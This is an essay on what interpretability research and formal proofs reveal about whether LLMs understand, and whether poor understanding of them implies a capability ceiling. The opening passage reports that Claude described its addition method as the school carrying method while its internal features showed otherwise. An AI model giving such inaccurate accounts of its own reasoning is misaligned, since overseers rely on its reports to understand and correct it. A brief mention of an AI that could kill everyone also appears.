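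The researchers asked Claude how it had got its answer. It said that it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the researchers found that the same features had been active as before, and none of them carried the 1. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. Its account of its own method is therefore poor evidence either for or against its ability to reason.

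The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in texts that contained no sums, such as a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number is the year minus 1959, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned something about addition that it could use wherever it was needed, which is difficult to explain as repeating memorised sums.

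### Tricks or an algorithm

A sceptic can describe these results as a pair of tricks that happen to give the right answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion about four other LLMs, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed a lot, that component mattered. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified could reproduce 96% of the model's performance on simple arithmetic.

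Nikankin and colleagues then examined the most important neurons and classified 91% of them as following simple rules. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. No single rule was enough to give the answer, but together the rules usually did. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other rules still made the right answer more likely. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

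*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three models, including GPT-J, represent a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The point's height gives the number's size, while its position around the staircase repeats at regular intervals, such as every ten numbers. In the reported algorithm for adding a and b, a few components bring the two helices together, later ones combine them into the helix for a + b, and the last ones read off the answer.

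The researchers took the idea from a much smaller network that Neel Nanda and colleagues had trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. In their version, the numbers wrapped around at 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 became 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues found that it was turning numbers into angles and adding them with the formulas for sines and cosines. It gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

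score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five values of k, the number of times the angle goes round the circle. Each cosine equals 1 if c is correct. With k = 1 alone, an answer that was one too high would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. With k = 40, say, the same wrong answer would score −0.61, so combining several values of k makes the correct answer stand out. Nobody had told the network about angles.

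The two accounts of GPT-J are closer than they seem. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 corresponds to one position on a circle of ten numbers, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 corresponds to a section of the staircase. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier evidence of circular features, but regard them as part of a larger mixture. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether that mixture should be called an algorithm.

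How far the method extends is also a factual question. Claude's method would work for two-digit numbers without a table of all 10,000 sums. Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 4 keeps the estimate within 4 of the right answer. There are 26 such multiples from 0 to 100, so 26² = 676 rough sums and 100 last-digit sums would be enough. For numbers up to 999, the same approach would need 251² + 100 = 63,101 entries, while the school method would still need only 100 and the rule for carrying. Claude may well estimate in some other way, but the example shows that a method can be much better than memorising and still much less general than carrying. Researchers can find out which kind of method a model has by giving it longer numbers to add.

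Nikankin and colleagues caution that the models they studied processed a number such as 226 as a single token, so they never received the separate digits that the school method uses. A model that processes numbers digit by digit might learn a quite different method.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether models had learned a map. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The models chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, which might seem to show that they had learned the streets.

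Vafa and colleagues used a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high to explain why legal moves might not show that a model knows the board. A player who knows nothing about the board and drops discs at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full. They therefore reconstructed the map implied by the taxi models' routes, and found that it included streets that could not exist and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers forced detours, the models' performance broke down. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

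In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the model that had learned from random journeys. They could tell from its internal activity which intersection it had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To check whether the model used this information, they edited the activity so that it represented a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then made the correct move from the new position. It never made that move without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

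The model failed because it sometimes confused its current intersection with another. It represented thousands of intersections by overlapping patterns, and late in a long journey, when the destination was still far away, the pattern for the current intersection grew weak. The pattern for another intersection could then dominate, and the model would make a turn that was legal there but not at its actual location. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of journeys with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

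In the two models trained on the shortest or nearly shortest routes, the same measure reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. These models contained some information about the direction of the destination but no good map, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion largely holds for them. All three models usually made legal turns and failed some tests, but only one had an accurate map. It could therefore be a mistake to infer that a model understands because it succeeds, or that it doesn't because it fails.

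### How much researchers can explain

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that this work will ever explain a large model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare an LLM to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce a leading model's behaviour to a paragraph, because a model that could be summarised so briefly probably wouldn't have needed terabytes of parameters. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that people can't fully explain their own decisions either, such as why they chose one parking space over the next.

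They also point to a poor record. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but its results barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that did one task, but those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

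The argument about size is most persuasive if the aim is to describe everything a model does. Much of what a model stores is facts, and a person asking whether it reasons doesn't need a list of them. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the components that mattered only to a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. Someone who knows that Claude combines an estimate with a last digit still doesn't know how often the estimate is too far out.

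Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from larger patterns of activity and ask what they represent, instead of building up from individual neurons. The taxi study did something similar, starting with the intersections and looking for a pattern corresponding to each. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism therefore applies mainly to research that builds up from individual neurons.

Researchers measure how much they have explained in different ways:

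| Study | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Performance on simple arithmetic that the chosen components reproduced | 96% |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Examples for which 50 neurons or fewer reproduced at least 95% of the behaviour | 14 of 15 |

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a small language model designed to be readable. Half of the examples needed no more than about 12 neurons. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is less impressive than it looks, because Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful explanations capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

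High percentages can also mislead, because components can be necessary for a task without revealing much about how the model does that task in particular. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two standard methods to find the components responsible for six tasks in five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' sets for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's sets for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Removing the components this method found for a task did, on average, only 0.7 percentage points more damage to that task than removing those it found for another. When they looked at individual neurons instead, they found task-specific sets, but the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next.

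*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field published in November, still states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anyone who waits for a complete account of a leading LLM before judging it will wait a long time. But the mechanism behind one ability can be good evidence about that ability before anyone can explain the rest of the model.

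### Whether any mechanism could count

If orderly mechanisms and messy ones both count against intelligence, nothing researchers find inside a model could count in favour of intelligence, because every mechanism is orderly, messy or some of each. Someone who dismissed the modular-addition network as "just an algorithm" and GPT-J as "just heuristics" would be applying this test. It would also rule out people, because the mechanisms in a brain fit the same description.

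Few critics make both complaints. Nikankin and colleagues say a robust algorithm would have been evidence of real comprehension, so they allow for a favourable result. Feser objects to computation as such, and wouldn't be more impressed by a messy one. But in a public argument, whichever critic is dissatisfied with a new finding can object to it, so the evidence can seem always to go against the machine. This resembles the AI effect, even if nobody involved has changed their mind.

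Saying in advance what would count avoids this, and the results for addition and the taxi models suggest four requirements for crediting a model with understanding a subject:

- The mechanism works on cases well beyond those in training.
- It is much smaller than a list of the cases it covers, which excludes Block's lookup table.
- Changing part of it changes the answers in the way the explanation predicts.
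- It usually prevails when a cruder mechanism in the same model favours a different answer.

The taxi models that learned from the shortest routes do badly on these requirements, though they choose legal turns almost as reliably as a model with a map. Claude's method of addition does well on the second and third requirements, but how well it does on the first depends on how it handles longer numbers.

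LLMs have particular trouble with the fourth. Beckmann and Queloz call an LLM a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working in parallel, without much central control. They cite research on syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Researchers found some components that followed the logic correctly and others that responded to whether the statements were plausible, and the second kind sometimes outweighed the first. Psychologists have found the same bias in people, so humans would also fail a requirement never to make this mistake. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut and override it. It is fair to ask the same of a model, and researchers could look for a mechanism that does this.

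It matters whether people set these requirements before or after seeing the results. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before testing them, but they didn't register their hypotheses in advance. Beckmann and Queloz's three kinds of understanding can be tested independently on models that nobody has examined yet, but not on the modular-addition results, which were known before they proposed the scheme.

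Meeting all four requirements for addition would not show that a model was intelligent in general. A pocket calculator also has a compact, general procedure for adding, and few people credit it with understanding. Unlike the calculator, the modular-addition network learned its procedure from examples, but this took thousands of passes through the data, and the procedure was fixed once training ended. Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which lets it work out a new principle for a new problem. In 2025 they judged that LLMs were usually weak at the fluid kind. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is strong evidence that later models are much better at it, but that evidence comes from Claude's output. To find corresponding evidence inside a model, researchers would have to identify the mechanism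 by which it comes up with a method it didn't already have.

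## Whether poor understanding of a system is evidence of a limit

A complete explanation of how a leading LLM works is a long way off, so people have to judge without one how far current methods can go. Some people argue that because we do not understand how these systems work, current methods cannot go far. This is a claim about a capability ceiling, a level of ability that a method cannot pass however much data, computation or refinement its developers give it.

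### Why the inference usually works

For most things that people build, poor understanding of how they work is evidence of a limit. Almost every way of putting a watch's parts together produces something that doesn't keep time, and watchmakers find a way that works by understanding what the parts do. Anyone who makes a working watch therefore very probably has that understanding. They also need it to improve the watch, since they can work out which part to change if they know why the watch runs slow in the cold. If someone selling a box of gears can't explain what any of them do, a buyer should doubt the seller's promise that it will soon be accurate to a second a year.

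Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, turned a similar thought into an argument that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, Barry Smith is a philosopher, and their book came out in 2022. In simplified form, they argue that:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
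3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think engineers will never build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow. They use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or an economy. Its parts and boundaries keep changing, it takes in energy from outside, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings and its past. They contrast this with a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in equations.

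### Does training get round the argument?

Developers of LLMs never wrote down a model of the brain, but Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that training does not remove the need for a model. They say that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, which an optimisation procedure has found instead of a person. They add that low training error predicts later performance only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. (The guarantee that Wilson uses to explain why networks generalise has the same condition.) They hold that human life never meets this condition because it is non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many cases can differ from what happens over time in any single case.

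They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The two relevant averages are

across players: (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

over time for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

If everyone starts with $100, the expected fortune after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because a very few players become immensely rich, but a typical player has about 52 cents. Someone who knew only the average across players would badly misjudge their own prospects.

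This is a good reason to doubt that success in training will carry over to a changing world. But Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that success isn't guaranteed, and they need to show that no network will ever do well enough. People's success isn't guaranteed either. In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) asks whether individuals cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If they don't, a machine need not do so to match them, and if they do, they rely on rough approximations, including computer models of hurricanes that Landgrebe and Smith would consider inadequate.

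In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport found a gap in step 4. He distinguishes "no known mathematics can model this" from the stronger claim that "no mathematics could ever model this". Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim, but he thinks their evidence supports only the weaker one, and he notes how often they write of "existing" or "known" methods. They cite Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that they offer no comparable proof about brains and appeal instead to the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

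Step 2 is also doubtful. Simon distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of the same type. Meteorologists may not be able to predict exactly where a real hurricane will come ashore, but they can simulate a storm that behaves like a hurricane. Similarly, an AGI would not have to predict what any actual person will say next.

The training of neural networks also raises a difficulty for the argument. Simon, much like Stein and Raidl, observes that training has features Landgrebe and Smith ascribe to complex systems, such as sensitivity to small differences, yet developers train networks all the time. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that every step is ordinary arithmetic, so the computer remains a logic system. But then "we can model it" means only that it runs on a computer, and the lack of a theory of the brain does not show that no intelligent program exists. Saba (2022),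 in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called the book's argument perhaps the strongest yet against AGI, but he also recalled John McCarthy's remark that people can build systems they cannot understand.

One claim in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) is easier to check. The paper argues that human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can emulate it and AGI is impossible. The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed six years later consisted of short typed conversations, whereas Landgrebe and Smith had in mind a machine that could handle any conversation. Even so, GPT-4.5 went a long way towards emulating dialogue, which they had thought mathematics could not describe.

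### Not understanding the machine, and not understanding people

Landgrebe and Smith start from what nobody knows about human beings, whereas people who say "we don't understand how this works" usually mean the machine. These two gaps in knowledge are easy to confuse, but they are separate. IBM's engineers knew how Deep Blue chose its moves but not how Kasparov chose his, and Deep Blue still won. Conversely, we could have a complete science of the brain and still not know what Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters compute.

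Poor understanding of human intelligence would hold engineers back if copying it were the only way to build intelligence, as step 2 claims, while poor understanding of the machine would hold them back if they had to design its mechanism by hand. Neither claim follows from the other, so each needs its own argument. Not understanding human intelligence does make it hard for sceptics and enthusiasts alike to say how far a machine is from matching it.

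### How much ignorance should change the odds

Bayes' rule, the rule for updating on evidence that applied to Deep Blue's win, makes it clear when poor understanding should lower expectations. Suppose that someone gives a method an even chance of ever reaching some ability it has not yet shown, and then learns that nobody understands how the method's products work. Let p be the probability of such poor understanding if the method will succeed, and q the probability of it if the method will fail. Starting from even odds,

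P(success | poor understanding) = p / (p + q)

The following numbers are only illustrative:

| How working systems come about | p | q | Chance of success afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People design them from theory | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| A search procedure finds them | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 50% | 75% | 40% |

When people design something from theory, as with watches, those who succeed nearly always understand what they have made, and those who fail often don't. Poor understanding is then strong evidence of failure, and learning of it lowers the chance of success from 50% to about 14%. When people find systems by search, they understand the successes as poorly as the failures, so poor understanding doesn't change the chance of success.

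The last row is for someone who can't tell which process is at work. For them, poor understanding lowers the chance of success to 40% and raises the probability that search is responsible from 50% to 72%. In deep learning, the process is known. Developers choose the training recipe, but gradient descent searches for the parameters, so the watchmaker's rule does not apply to the learned mechanism.

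The two 90% figures are debatable. Developers who understand a network can repair its faults more easily, so perhaps p should be 85% and q 95%, which gives 47%. But a network that can do more may also be harder to understand, so p might instead be 95% and q 85%, which gives 53%. Both changes are much smaller than the fall to 14%.

The underlying disagreement between sceptics and enthusiasts is therefore about how capability is produced, and in particular how much a search can find without a designer's understanding to guide it. A search can fail in practice by taking too long. In *Perceptrons*, their study of an early kind of neural network, Minsky and Papert (1969) discussed a theorem that training will eventually find the right settings if they exist. They thought this assurance was empty in practice, because a machine that simply tried every setting would find them too. For some geometrical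 tasks, they reported that the time needed could grow faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. They concluded that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

They expected readers to object that people can learn almost anything. They answered that people have highly structured brains and grow up in a highly structured culture. An LLM starts from random parameters, but it trains on a huge written record of that culture, which may provide some of the same structure. Whether it provides enough is a serious question. Sceptics who argue that the data are too thin or the search too slow are giving a reason to expect a limit, but our poor understanding of the system is not a reason to expect one.

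### Uncertainty in both directions

Ignorance does have consequences for anyone making a forecast. Imagine two forecasters who estimate the longest task that some method will ever be able to complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both give a middle estimate of ten hours. One understands the method well and is 95% sure that the ceiling lies between 7 and 14 hours. The other doesn't, and can say only that it is between 1 and 100 hours. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they differ as follows:

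| Ceiling | Forecaster who understands the method | Forecaster who doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 hours | Practically 0% | About 9% |
| Above 50 hours | Practically 0% | About 9% |

The less someone knows about a system, the more probability they should give to both disappointment and surprising success. Only a well-informed forecaster can justifiably say that it "cannot go far", because that is a confident claim about its upper limit.

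The same reasoning counts against confident optimism. Someone who predicts that scores will keep rising without knowing why they have risen doesn't know what would stop the rise. Poor understanding of a model also makes its failures harder to anticipate, as Pomerleau found at the bridge. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) suggested that Landgrebe and Smith had identified an obstacle to making AI safe rather than to making it powerful. The reviewer wrote that people build things they don't understand all the time, but that systems this complex may never have formal safety guarantees.

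### What tests can establish

Without a theory, people rely on tests, which are much better at showing what a system can do than what it can't. If a model solves a new problem without guessing or recalling the answer from its training data, that success sets a lower bound on its ability.

Failures rarely set an upper bound on a model's ability. Suppose a model fails 100 problems out of 100. If its chance of solving each one were p, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is below 5% for any p above about 3%. A researcher can be fairly confident that the model solves fewer than 3% of such problems with that prompt, those tools and that amount of time. The calculation doesn't apply to other prompts or tools. A model that loses its place while listing the 255 moves that solve the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi might still write a short program that prints them all.

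Sometimes a model fails a test because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that developers long used to show how well their models could program. Landgrebe and Smith describe OpenAI's audit of 138 of these problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. OpenAI's team found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected correct solutions. Anyone who took those results as the limit of the model's ability would have been partly measuring flaws in the test.

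The audit also showed that a test can overstate a model's ability. Systems from several developers could reproduce some official solutions without working them out, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. When SWE-bench Pro came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. SWE-bench Pro includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen, but its problems are also longer and harder, so memorization explains only part of the gap.

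Landgrebe and Smith write that the flaws weaken the case that models have general intelligence but don't show that the ability is absent. But they predict that tests which keep changing will show that machines can't handle sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026. Six weeks later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a very long sequence that nobody had written before. They could reply that mathematics, unlike life, has fixed rules, but their prediction as worded makes no exception for mathematics.

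Even a perfect test of one model would not reveal a capability ceiling, because the ceiling applies to every model the method could produce.

### A limit that Minsky and Papert proved

To establish a ceiling, somebody has to reason about every possible product of a method at once, and this takes understanding. The smallest example is the claim that a single artificial neuron can't compute "exactly one of the two", the function for which the network of nine numbers needed a second layer. Let the neuron fire when w₁x + w₂y exceeds a threshold t. It must do the following:

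- Stay silent when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative.
- Fire when only x is 1, so w₁ > t.
- Fire when only y is 1, so w₂ > t.

Adding the last two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least as large as t. The neuron therefore also fires when both inputs are 1, when it should not. No choice of weights avoids this, so more training or data cannot help.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results about perceptrons, machines that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. The kind they studied has many small detectors, each covering part of a picture, that feed their outputs into a single artificial neuron, whose firing means "yes". They showed that if each detector covers only a small region, no perceptron can correctly determine, for every figure, whether it is in one piece.

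Their proof uses a long figure that starts in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two. To answer correctly, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold after either change alone. Since no detector covers both ends, making both changes raises the total by the sum of the two separate increases. Suppose the threshold is 0, the total starts at −1 and each change adds 2. The total is then 1 after either change and 3 after both, so the perceptron wrongly answers "one piece" when both ends have changed. A perceptron fails on "exactly one of the two" for the same reason.

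The proof covers every setting of a perceptron's weights, so it would hold even if nobody could read the weights or tell what a particular perceptron had learned. Opacity therefore doesn't prevent people from proving a limit, as long as they understand the architecture.

Minsky and Papert were much less certain about networks with more layers. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022) quotes a passage in which they reported an "intuitive judgment" that extending their work to many layers was "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem. At the time, no widely known method could train such networks. The judgement proved wrong after backpropagation provided an efficient way to calculate the slopes for every layer.

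In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, had shown serious limits of single-layer networks but was misleading in suggesting that such networks were the heart of the whole approach. Researchers had since trained other networks, and he described one that learned "exactly one of the two" after 2,232 rounds of practice. He wondered whether to be impressed that it had learned this at all or that it had learned so slowly. He and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years and knew them extremely well, yet when they tried to prove what they believed about them, it sometimes took years more to find a proof or to discover that the belief was badly flawed. If experts' intuitions were that unreliable for so simple a machine, intuitions about the limits of LLMs deserve little confidence.

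### What transformers cannot do in one go

Researchers have since proved limits on the transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a network of simple threshold units, like those in the nine-number example, can solve without needing more layers for longer inputs. Their proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

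One task is to work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of swaps. Most computer scientists believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody had proved it when these papers appeared. If they are right, any transformer that has to answer at once will fail when the list is long enough, however it was trained. Merrill and Sabharwal see this limit as a consequence of the transformer's parallelism, which also makes training on a massive scale practical. They expect any other highly parallel architecture to have similar limits.

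However, an LLM doesn't have to answer at once. It can write down the order of the cups after the first swap, read that back, apply the second swap, and continue. Each step is easy, and the number of steps can grow with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that with enough intermediate steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. The original limit still holds for a model that answers at once, but users can let the model write out intermediate steps instead.

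A proof that a network can do something shows only that some setting of its parameters would work, whereas a proof that it can't covers every setting. Landgrebe and Smith point out that although a large enough network can provably approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, training may never find the right parameters. Similarly, the theorem about intermediate steps doesn't show that any actual LLM has learned to use them well.

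### Do small errors have to add up?

LeCun has a well-known argument that LLMs must fail on long answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives it in the form he used in 2023. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a 1,000-token answer contains no mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one in 23,000. Reducing the error rate makes a correct answer more likely, but at any fixed rate above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain a mistake.

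The arithmetic is correct, but LeCun's argument needs further assumptions. The formula treats errors as independent of one another, and the conclusion that the answer fails requires every error to matter and none to be corrected. Relaxing the last two assumptions changes the result enormously, even with the same 1% error rate:

| Assumption | Chance that a 1,000-token answer succeeds |
| --- | --- |
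| Every error is fatal | 0.004% |
| Only 50 of the tokens are critical | 61% |
| The model corrects 90% of its errors | 37% |
| The model corrects 99% of its errors | 90% |

Many tokens are not critical, because a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways. *Beyond Exponential Decay* keeps the per-token calculation but distinguishes tokens by how much they depend on distant text. It also cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall during an answer, and that the most common of several answers tends to be more accurate than a single one. This would be surprising if errors simply accumulated in each answer.

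Whether a model can correct its errors depends partly on what counts as the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of LeCun's argument that measures how far the output is from a reference text and assumes that later tokens never bring it closer. This suits a transcript, where a wrong word stays wrong, but not a chain of thought in which the model corrects a false step and only the final result matters.

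Dropping independence can also make matters worse, because a model reads its own mistakes as it continues. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this. If the error rate is q when everything so far is correct, and c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps, the error rate at step t is about

q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With invented values of 0.1% for q and 0.005 for c, the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.2% by step 500. So LeCun's formula isn't even a reliable worst case. How errors affect each other depends on the mechanism the model has learned. People have to measure this, because they can't deduce it from the fact that the model produces tokens one at a time.

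The Riemann proof shows how much correction can achieve. The compact version has 76,000 lines. If each line had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong and nobody could correct the errors, the chance of a flawless proof would be 0.9999⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05%. But Lean reports the lines it can't accept, so a human or machine author can repair them and run the check again.

LeCun's argument has more force where nothing catches mistakes the way Lean does. Sutskever's model made new errors while correcting old ones, fixing one bug by bringing back another. If compounding errors are a real obstacle, LLMs should do much worse on long tasks whose mistakes stay hidden until the end than on equally long tasks where something reveals each mistake as it happens. Researchers can test this without examining a model's parameters.

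## How past predictions of limits turned out

Many technologies worked well before anyone could explain them, so poor understanding of a technology does not show that it cannot go far. But people also spent centuries pursuing methods that they did not understand and that could never have succeeded. In the case of AI, some people predicted what it would not do, and others expected too much of it.

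### Steam engines, medicines and gold

Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine in 1712. Engineers improved on it over the next century, largely by trial and error, and by the 1830s the best engines in Cornwall did more than ten times as much work per bushel of coal. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were still almost a matter of chance. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, took shape only around 1850.

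Thermodynamics then revealed a ceiling. If an engine takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature T₂, both measured from absolute zero, the largest share of the heat it can turn into work is

1 − T₂ / T₁

An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K) can turn at most about 19% of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines converted about 1% at best. An observer in 1750 would have been badly wrong to take the lack of a theory of heat engines as a sign that they were near their limit, and an inventor would have been just as wrong to promise to turn all the heat into work.

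Doctors have also used treatments they didn't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane didn't discover how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. But doctors bled patients for some two thousand years with no better understanding, and mostly harmed them. Aspirin worked, and doctors could establish this by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't.

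People can also lose a cure because they don't understand why it works. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. Many doctors believed that the acid prevented the disease, so in the 1860s the navy saw no harm in switching to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened voyages so much that nobody noticed the juice was less effective until men on long polar expeditions began to get scurvy. Like Pomerleau's network at the bridge, the treatment failed because conditions changed and nobody knew what it had depended on.

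Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to make gold from metals such as lead. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and removing even one proton takes millions of electronvolts of energy. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per atom, and the heat of a furnace supplies about a tenth of an electronvolt, so no recipe or hotter furnace could have worked. In 1980 physicists at Berkeley used a particle accelerator to make a minute quantity of gold from bismuth.

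Alchemy had a real limit that alchemists couldn't see. A modern chemist with the same furnace would also fail to make gold, so their ignorance didn't cause the limit. The steam engineers had no theory either, so ignorance doesn't distinguish the two groups. Early results were a better clue, and people could see them at the time. Newcomen's engine pumped water from the start and later engines pumped more, whereas alchemists never made any gold to improve on.

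### What people mean by calling AI alchemy

In "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He wrote that alchemists had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt, and that this early success kept them trying to turn lead into gold. He thought programs that solved simple puzzles were misleading AI researchers in the same way. He later compared the field to someone climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber gets measurably closer with each branch until the tree ends, so partial success doesn't rule out a limit.

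Dreyfus thought nobody understood human skills such as recognising a face or sizing up a situation, which in his view people do without following rules. He was not objecting to opaque machines, since programmers had written the rules of the programs he criticised by hand and could read them. He was largely right about the programs of his day. Neural networks have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone having to state the rules. If Dreyfus was right that nobody can write such skills down, the builders of a machine that has them probably won't be able to explain it fully.

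In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, complained about opacity at the field's main conference, saying that "machine learning has become alchemy". He described an engineer whose network stopped learning after somebody changed the way the software rounded numbers. But he did not predict a limit to what machine learning could do. He said that alchemy had worked, giving people metallurgy, dyes and better glass, and that it was good enough for photo-sharing services. He wanted something more reliable for systems that affect health care and public debate.

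LeCun called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He said engineering had nearly always come before theory, citing examples such as the telescope and the steam engine. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because the theory was lacking. His examples show that a technology can work without a theory, which Rahimi had not denied. They don't address Rahimi's worry about reliability, which the navy's experience with limes supports. Because the examples are all inventions that succeeded, they also don't show how many attempts without a theory failed.

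*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AI today is more like alchemy than chemistry, a comparison they use to warn of danger. They think developers could still grow a superintelligence, and that it could kill everyone even if no human could ever understand it. Their example of something people once found mysterious is fire, which people cooked with long before chemists could explain it.

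Of these writers, only Dreyfus used alchemy to predict a limit, and he was writing about programs that people could read.

### An object on a table, and a wall

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLMs could not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this". Within about a year, chatbots could easily answer a question about it.

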